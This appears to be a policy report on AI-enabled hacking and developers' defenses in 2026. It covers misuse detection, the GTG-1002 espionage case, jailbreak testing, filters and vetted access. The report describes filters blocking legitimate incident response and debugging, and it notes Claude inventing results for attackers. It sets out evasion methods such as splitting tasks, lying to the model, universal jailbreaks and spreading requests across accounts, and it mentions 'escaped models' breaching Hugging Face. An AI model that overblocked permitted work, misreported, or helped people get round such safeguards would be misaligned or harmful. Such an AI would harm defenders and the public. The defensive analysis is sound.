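A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too. OpenAI released its first model rated High in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for another model, Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, restricted who could reach them, and added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. It also required Astra to pass behavioural tests before its own staff could use the model. Work that did not meet the new rules had to pause.

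A Critical rating does not prevent a release. OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient and launched Astra two days after confirming the rating, though it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The rating looks cautious, because the definition calls for "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular also found that the model had no success against fully hardened targets. The caution is sensible, since OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

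Anthropic does not appear to have an equivalent level for hacking, so officials can't point to a score at which the company has promised to act. The Responsible Scaling Policy thresholds that it applies to Mythos 5.1 cover chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, and it reports cyber results separately. Those results still affect the release. The public gets the model as Claude Fable, with filters that block risky work, and vetted users get it as Mythos, with fewer restrictions. Because version 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic set Fable's filters to block more than strictly necessary.

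Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's approach. It sets a "critical capability level" for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm, and a lower threshold as an early warning.

Such definitions leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Some companies have revised their frameworks since, but OpenAI's definition uses "many" and "hardened" without saying how to measure those either.

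### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

Finding a flaw is also the first step towards fixing it. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum therefore expects companies to weigh a model's benefits to defenders when they assess its risks.

People who expect defenders to have the advantage point out that defenders can search their own systems first, with full access to the code and settings, and that once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it. Some evidence supports this. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real ones. After the attacks on the browser and the operating system, Astra wrote reports and patches for the flaws it had used. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, the version of Astra for vetted defenders completed every task in finding,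 analysing and patching flaws.

Attackers may gain a lasting advantage because a patch protects only those who install it. Attackers can target victims who haven't, and "The Last Ones" resembles the networks such victims run. Defenders may also be losing the advantage of having the source code to themselves. Given four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2 percent of 262 challenges that involved working out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 percent.

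Neither side has shown what happens across the whole economy. The defensive successes come from organisations with skilled engineers and early access to the best models, both of which a small water company lacks. The attackers' successes come mostly from simulations without defenders. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks, but much of that evidence comes from the AI companies' own security teams, and attackers' use of AI doesn't by itself show that they are causing more damage than before.

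The outcome probably depends on how quickly people install fixes. If AISI's estimate of the gap holds, defenders have roughly four to seven months between the release of a strong closed model and the arrival of an open-weight model with similar skills. A software company that uses the closed model straight away can fix many of the flaws in its products in that time, but a hospital that updates its systems once a year may still be running the unfixed versions when the open-weight model arrives.

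## How do developers notice hackers among their customers?

Developers look for misuse much as banks look for card fraud. Software scans the traffic for suspicious patterns, and investigators review what it flags. This has ended several large hacking campaigns, though often only after the attackers had broken into someone's systems. It also takes a lot of the investigators' time, because so few customers are hackers that even an accurate detector flags many more innocent customers than guilty ones.

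### From a first flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides its investigators' work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's published cases follow roughly the same steps.

Detection often starts with software. Classifiers score traffic for signs of an attack, and simpler rules search for known traces, such as a string of code from earlier malware. Anthropic uses both, according to Logan Graham's written testimony for the December 2025 hearing, printed by the House Committee on Homeland Security. He mentioned YARA rules, a standard format in which security analysts describe such traces. Other checks look at how the account connects rather than what the customer writes, for instance whether it goes through a reseller that hides where its users are.

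Investigators also look for other accounts run by the same people. The accounts may share servers or log in through the same proxy, an intermediary computer that hides where traffic comes from. Sometimes the link comes from outside evidence, as when OpenAI (2025) found that the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware.

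A person then reads the activity to work out what the customer was doing and, if possible, who the customer is. Some customers make this easier by describing their work in their requests. In one case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people behind a set of apparently fake social media accounts asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described their security precautions.

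Other cases begin with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a customer producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Tips are valuable because a developer may see only the drafting of a text, while outsiders see what happens to it afterwards.

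Once the company is sure enough of the misuse, it bans the accounts, warns victims when it thinks it should, and may pass evidence to the authorities and other developers. It also uses the case to improve its detectors. Banned users can return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and the platform's operator was back within days.

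### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in the 2025 spying campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company noticed the group in mid-September of that year. The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

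The hackers built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate copies of Claude. For most jobs, Claude used the kind of ordinary open-source tools that professional security testers use. The hackers also lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Each job looked legitimate to anyone who couldn't see the rest.

People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scanning a network to breaking in, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Graham later gave a preliminary estimate that the model had done the work of a ten-person team with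 one human manager.

In this work, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were already public. The hackers had to check every result, and Anthropic concluded that these errors were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began prototyping a system to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

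Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, partly because it contained no indicators of compromise. Indicators of compromise are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let defenders check their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic also named no victims and gave no evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. Its figure of 80 to 90 percent is hard to check because it didn't say what it was counting, such as tasks, requests or hours.

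Graham's testimony a month later answered some of these doubts. He said the hackers had kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and had taken Chinese national holidays off. He also cited the network they used to hide and their choice of targets. Working hours are evidence of where people live but not of who employs them, so the claim of state sponsorship depends mostly on the network and the targets. Anthropic has published little detail about either. Graham added that the company had taken steps to share technical indicators with partners, including other frontier developers.

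Congress does not seem to have confirmed Anthropic's account independently. The House Homeland Security Committee cited only the company's own report and a Wall Street Journal article in its letter inviting Anthropic to testify. The general account is plausible because Anthropic has now described several other groups that work in a similar way, but that evidence also comes from the company. Anthropic published indicators for many of the newer cases, which makes them easier to check.

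### Why it took two weeks

At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said he understood that Anthropic had needed about two weeks to realise the attack was happening. He asked why it took so long and how the company would catch the next one faster. Graham first pointed out that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the attack in the end. He then gave three reasons for the delay, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Homeland Security:

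- the hackers used a private network that made their traffic hard to trace;
- they broke the attack into parts that looked harmless one at a time;
- they deceived the model about the purpose of the work.

He didn't say how quickly Anthropic could now catch a similar campaign, and Magaziner moved on without pressing him.

In his written testimony, Graham counted the two weeks from the first confirmed attack to detection. The response took another ten days, so some of the accounts may have stayed open for more than three weeks after the attacks began. Attacks can move much faster than that. In a criminal case from Anthropic's 2026 report, the intruders went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that needs days to notice an attacker can stop later break-ins, but probably not the first one.

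Magaziner suggested that developers should instantly flag any request to look for vulnerabilities. But security staff routinely make such requests, as do programmers checking their own code. If only 1 percent of a developer's 10 million customers made them, his rule would flag 100,000 people.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a much better detector has this problem. Suppose 100 of the 10 million accounts are malicious, and a detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest.

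| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The detector flags about 10,095 accounts, of which 95, or 0.9 percent, are malicious. It is accurate by most standards, but innocent accounts outnumber malicious ones 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces thousands of false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 100,000, a hundredth of its current rate.

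If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per account, one round of flags takes about 2,500 hours, or a week's work for 63 people. If the company instead banned every flagged account automatically, it would cut off 10,000 innocent customers to stop 95 attackers. Royal Hansen of Google told the hearing that his company has used AI without human involvement for almost a decade to protect Gmail, Chrome and its app store. Automatic decisions are easier to accept there because a mistake may only put an email in the wrong folder, while a mistaken ban could shut down a business's software.

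A second check would help a lot if it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes. It would leave about 90 malicious accounts and 10 innocent ones flagged. In practice, the mistakes are related. Both checks would flag a professional hired to test a bank's defences, because that person does the same work as a hacker, but with the bank's permission.

Detectors that judge single requests can also flag innocent customers who send many of them. If 0.1 percent of innocent requests trigger a flag at random, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one. The developer therefore has to wait for several flags on one account before it acts, and attackers can avoid detection by spreading their requests across accounts. If the threshold is ten flags, a hacker with 20 suspicious requests can send one from each of 20 accounts and never reach it.

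The best defense against attackers who spread their work across many accounts is to link those accounts. Suppose an attacker uses 20 accounts and the detector has only a 20 percent chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the detector will catch at least one account almost 99 percent of the time, and one is enough if investigators can trace the other 19 from it. Extra accounts protect attackers only as long as nobody can connect them, which is why the private network in the GTG-1002 case was as important as the number of accounts.

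Investigators also need to know which flags to read first. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but this was the strongest sign of a dangerous customer on Anthropic's risk scale. The number of different hacking techniques was a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its software chained the techniques into a whole attack, so Anthropic is developing detectors that look for such chains.

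The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to more dangerous use, but concede better detection may have contributed. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the figures don't measure the share of all hackers on Claude who are dangerous.

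### Scams look like ordinary conversation

The most detailed official questions about detection concern scams. On 11 December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, and Josh Hawley wrote to AI companies including Anthropic and Google. They cited FBI figures showing that reported losses to scams and other cybercrime rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Their letter to Anthropic, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2025), contains 16 requests, with replies due by 14 January 2026.

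The senators asked Anthropic for annual figures for each model: how many violations its own tools found, how many it learned of from users or other outsiders, how many accounts it closed, and how many of those a person had reviewed first. They also asked how many people work on preventing scams, how the company keeps banned users from coming back, whether it checks for a criminal network or a foreign government behind an account, and how it tells a business's mass mailing from a scam while respecting customers' privacy.

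The companies' threat reports mostly describe selected cases and don't give such totals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) comes closest. It reports more than 40 networks disrupted between February 2024 and October 2025, but this figure combines scams, hacking, propaganda and state surveillance. Some of the networks used ChatGPT for scam scripts, translation and impersonation, and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) traces them to probable bases in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

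Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI had also banned scammers who posed as law firms and US officials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. The agency's staff wrote some prompts by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot.

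A larger case from Anthropic's 2026 report shows why scams are hard to spot from text alone. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April, Claude supplied over 4,700 fake personalities that talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages, or up to 94 per person. The studio also paid real people to make video calls so that users would believe the fake personalities were real.

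The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist, so a filter that reads one conversation at a time would have had little evidence of the scam. The accounts were more suspicious because most of them came through Chinese proxy networks. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse, without having to recognise a scam.

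### Hackers in the 2026 reports

Anthropic's September report covers eight months and includes state spies, criminals and a lone activist.

| Group | Targets | What the group reached |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
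| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Companies in several industries | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking group, two of them students | About 50 organisations | Student data, a retailer's live systems and citizens' records |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | Internal access to at least 14 |
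| Russian-speaking criminals | Hotel and payment platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and an AI supplier's access keys |

The activist got into a third of the organisations on his list, though they were probably easier targets than GTG-1002's. The Russian spies used AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it went undetected. Part of the Russian case has outside support, because Microsoft's threat researchers had already described the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi in July.

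Several of these attackers used someone else's account. Businesses that build Claude into their products identify themselves with an API key, a long password that their software sends with every request. Companies sometimes leave these keys in public code by mistake, and attackers search for them. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the real owners. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the developer, such an attacker looks like an established customer who pays on time, and the key's owner may be the first to notice, when an unexpectedly large bill arrives.

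Requests to a model can also come from malware instead of a suspicious customer at a keyboard. Hansen told the December hearing that Google had found malware that calls an AI model while it runs, to write malicious scripts, disguise its own code or create new functions when it needs them. The request may then come from the victim's computer and ask only for a short script. Closing the account that the malware depends on could disable those functions. Hansen called the development "still nascent". He said in his oral testimony that attackers were deploying such malware, but he wrote in his statement that they were experimenting with it, which may be the safer description.

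### What developers can't see

A developer can watch only the traffic on its own servers. Anthropic acknowledged in its GTG-1002 report that it could see only how the hackers used Claude, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The platform for virologists sent requests to a more permissive model when Claude was expected to refuse them. An attacker who uses an open-weight model escapes this monitoring altogether.

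A developer doesn't always keep the records it needs to investigate misuse, even on its own servers. It agrees with some business customers not to store their prompts or replies. The platform for virologists used a service with such an agreement to hide its content, and its users continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. A ban also can't undo work a customer has already finished. Anthropic closed the account of a consultant who had used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system runs on local models and still works without him.

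The published cases are only the ones developers caught, and Anthropic says it chose its September examples because they were notable, not typical. It found no hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period covered. Their safeguards may have worked, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if the best attackers had escaped notice.

Outside tips give a rough estimate of how much misuse a developer misses. If outsiders report 20 malicious accounts in a year and the developer had already caught 15 of them, it is probably catching about three-quarters of the kind of misuse that outsiders notice, though perhaps much less of the kind that leaves no visible victim. In their scam letter, Hassan and Hawley asked for separate counts of cases found by the company's own tools and cases reported by outsiders. To make this estimate, they would also have needed to ask how many cases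 appeared in both counts.

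## Can refusals, filters and identity checks stop a determined attacker?

By the time a developer bans a hacker, its model has usually given some help. Developers therefore also try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse, filtering requests and replies, restricting suspicious accounts and checking who their customers are. These safeguards probably stop most casual misuse, and they make hacking slower and riskier for experts, but they don't reliably stop experts who keep trying. In 2026 the UK's AISI got around OpenAI's safeguards against hacking in every round of tests. Attackers can also avoid the safeguards by downloading an open-weight model that is a few months behind the leading models.

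### The same request can come from a defender or an intruder

Filters and the detectors that flag accounts cannot easily distinguish a tester hired by a bank from a thief, who can also claim to have permission. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories for Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model it released in June 2026.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
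|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
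| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Even the prohibited category includes work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether their security software detects an intruder. Anthropic blocks this work because it helps attackers far more than defenders.

An attacker can also split a harmful job into parts that each look benign, as GTG-1002 did. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra are better at using context from several conversations, though this will help less when the parts come from unlinked accounts.

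### Refusals and classifiers

As a first layer of defense, developers train the model on examples of harmful requests until it usually declines them. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and it discourages amateurs who ask for an attack in plain words. It works less well against people who lie about their purpose, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

OpenAI tested its models' refusals with a set of jailbreaks for hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 percent.

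Classifiers are the second layer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes two stages that cover every conversation. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns hacking or biological and chemical dangers. If it does, a second model checks it against OpenAI's rules and blocks high-risk replies. The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal calculations as it writes. If these classifiers suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply for a further check.

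The whole system caught 94.8 percent of the biological cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples, but only 80.6 percent of the hacking cases. The hacking figure may be lower partly because much legitimate security work resembles an attack.

Anthropic reduces such misses by blocking more harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the filters block a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. On hacking tests, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card. Legitimate programmers paying for Fable 5 also sometimes get the older model, even for routine debugging.

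### Limits on accounts

Account limits can make repeated attempts harder. When an account sets off enough warnings, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, remove its access to advanced hacking abilities or ban it. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attack that needs a new jailbreak for each exchange becomes exponentially harder as it gets longer. If an attack has 50 steps and the attacker gets each one past the filters 90 percent of the time, the chance of completing all 50 without a block is about 0.5 percent. But if the attacker can retry blocked steps, the attack takes only about 56 attempts on average. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on blocks leading to bans, and on banned attackers finding it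 hard to get new accounts.

These limits can also restrict innocent people who share an account with a suspect. A business that builds GPT-5.6 into its own product can label each end user's requests, so OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole business.

Investigators also need records. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be stored for 30 days, and acknowledges that this has reduced customers' goodwill towards it. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced an arrangement for the later Fable 5.1 that will let eligible customers keep the data in a cloud environment they control.

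### Identity checks

An identity check gives the developer some of the information that a request lacks. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals verify their identity and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Those who pass can use the models for more sensitive work, such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals must also turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

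In August OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work that refuses researchers' requests far less often, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026).

Identity checks should keep out most amateurs and many criminals, who don't want to leave a name. They are weaker against a state service that can set up a plausible security company, and they don't stop a verified employee from misusing the model. Someone who steals a verified account also gets its privileges, which is a good reason to require stronger account security. Honest users lose time and privacy to the checks, and independent researchers may find it harder than large companies to prove what they do.

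### How long the safeguards hold up against experts

The most worrying jailbreaks are universal ones, which work on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each. An attacker who has one can use it to get through all 50 steps.

AISI has looked for jailbreaks for years. In December 2025, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that AISI's team had broken the safeguards of every model it had tested. But the effort required had risen a lot. One model took about 10 minutes to break, and another released six months later took more than seven hours. Davies attributed the increase mainly to companies' spending on safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

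Protection also varied by type of harm and by company. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found the largest gains only for certain kinds of request, so the best figure a company quotes may describe its protection against biological weapons rather than hacking.

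The most detailed 2026 evidence on hacking concerns GPT-5.6. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a standard set of hacking tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same as the normal model. With the safeguards on, it solved 10 percent at first and none after OpenAI improved them.

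That zero applies only to the one jailbreak. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Some worked for long tasks in which the model searched for flaws and developed exploits. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Unlike a real attacker, AISI's testers knew the exact rules, could read the safety model's reasoning and saw immediately which requests the classifiers flagged. A real attacker would probably need longer and might lose several accounts. But RAND estimates that even a lone professional can spend weeks on an operation and a criminal group months, so a safeguard that lasts hours against specialists may not last long enough. An amateur could also use a jailbreak that someone else has published.

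Fable 5 did better than GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still knew of none on 30 June, though it expects someone to find one eventually. Fable 5's larger safety margin may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.6 lets ordinary users do more security work. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's total doesn't show how long each group worked or what it could see.

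On 30 June, Anthropic also announced a programme that lets outside researchers submit jailbreaks for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The number of reports will be hard to interpret without knowing how many people looked for jailbreaks, how long they spent, and how serious their findings were.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then prompted Fable into identifying several software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon alerted the government, according to Duncan (2026) in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*.

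On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, effective immediately. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

In its letter, the department cited powers to control exports of technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details, and Duncan reported on 18 June that the government had still not explained its decision publicly.

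Anthropic obeyed the order but raised three main objections:

- *The jailbreak was narrow.* It did not open up a wide range of hacking abilities, and the flaws it exposed were minor and already known.
- *Other models could do the same.* Anthropic later reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.
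- *No developer could meet the standard.* If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, Anthropic argued, companies would have to stop releasing new frontier models.

The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

More than 50 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026). They argued that defenders were losing a valuable tool while attackers still had other models. Joshua Saxe, one of the signatories, said Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding flaws, but only an incremental improvement on models already available. Another signatory, Alex Stamos, called the order an overreaction. He said Anthropic and whoever had reported the jailbreak disagreed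 about its severity, so Anthropic's account may not be the only reasonable one.

Andrew Garbarino, the House Homeland Security chairman, said the administration was right to treat advanced hacking abilities as a national security matter but warned against depriving defenders of the best tools, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*. Several Democrats suspected other motives, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military and surveillance uses of the company's models.

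Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners". Bove puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an immediate shutdown looks weak, but the government has not published an analysis that would let outsiders judge.

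Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is for others to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever the model produced. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score at or near zero. Such a scale would be useful in the next dispute, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring.

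The episode also raised the question of whether developers should collect proof of nationality. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need such controls. With nationality checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But the checks would do little against foreign spies using stolen American accounts, and would require millions of ordinary customers to hand over identity documents.

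### Filters can lock out the people under attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, whose security team tried to use leading commercial AI models to help reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code, so the team ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model itself also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

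Hugging Face did not name the commercial models, but Open Source For You (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. If Fable 5 was one of them, it did not meet Anthropic's own standard, which lists log analysis and incident response as benign.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. He also claimed that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These are good examples of excessive blocking, but they don't show that a stronger model should help everyone with the same tasks. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that they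 let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". The company was more cautious in its disclosure, where it said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Soni and Singh of Reuters report fears that the refusals will drive customers to Chinese companies. Nvidia responded by launching an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, according to Platformer.

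OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme after the breach. That should help in a future attack, but vetting works best when it is done before an emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Few small organisations have the equipment or staff to do this, so they would benefit most from a quick way to get approval during an attack.

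### What open-weight models leave of the case for safeguards

If attackers could get equally good help from an open-weight model, safeguards on closed models would mainly inconvenience honest users. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on narrow hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. This gap suggests that safeguards on closed models still delay attackers somewhat. The open models' own safeguards barely slowed the testers.

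The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker content with easy victims may prefer many cheap attempts with it to one attempt with a better model.

The gap is wider on harder tasks. In July's joint AISI and CAISI test of exploit writing, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder. But CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off. An attacker who can't break Fable 5's filters gets roughly the abilities of Opus 4.8, under Anthropic's monitoring. GLM-5.2, whose use nobody monitors, already matches the slightly older Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks.

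The best closed models have improved since then, as Astra's results show. AISI also warned that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in ability that closed models made in April. Safeguards are therefore most valuable on the newest models, while defenders use those models to fix flaws that open models can't yet find. Many attackers also haven't switched to open models. Those in Anthropic's September report still used Claude although open-weight models were available, which gave the company a chance to catch them.

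Once open-weight models can do a task as well as closed models, there is much less reason to block it on the closed ones. Developers could then relax their filters for that task but keep watching for customers who combine permitted tasks into an attack. Anthropic has begun to do something like this. Its system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes filters that allow some searching for software flaws while aiming to block the same risky work as before.

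## Who gets the strongest models first, and what happens to the flaws they find?

Anthropic and OpenAI give their best hacking models to selected defenders first, so that the defenders can fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. So far the defenders have found flaws much faster than anyone can fix them. By June 2026, the first users of Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Later in the year, models also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which a patch to a single product can't fix.

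### How developers choose the first users

Under vetted access, a developer offers a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, when it withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

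About 150 more organisations from over 15 countries joined Project Glasswing in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic looked for partners where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

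OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is also open to individuals, but the company at first limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a smaller group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

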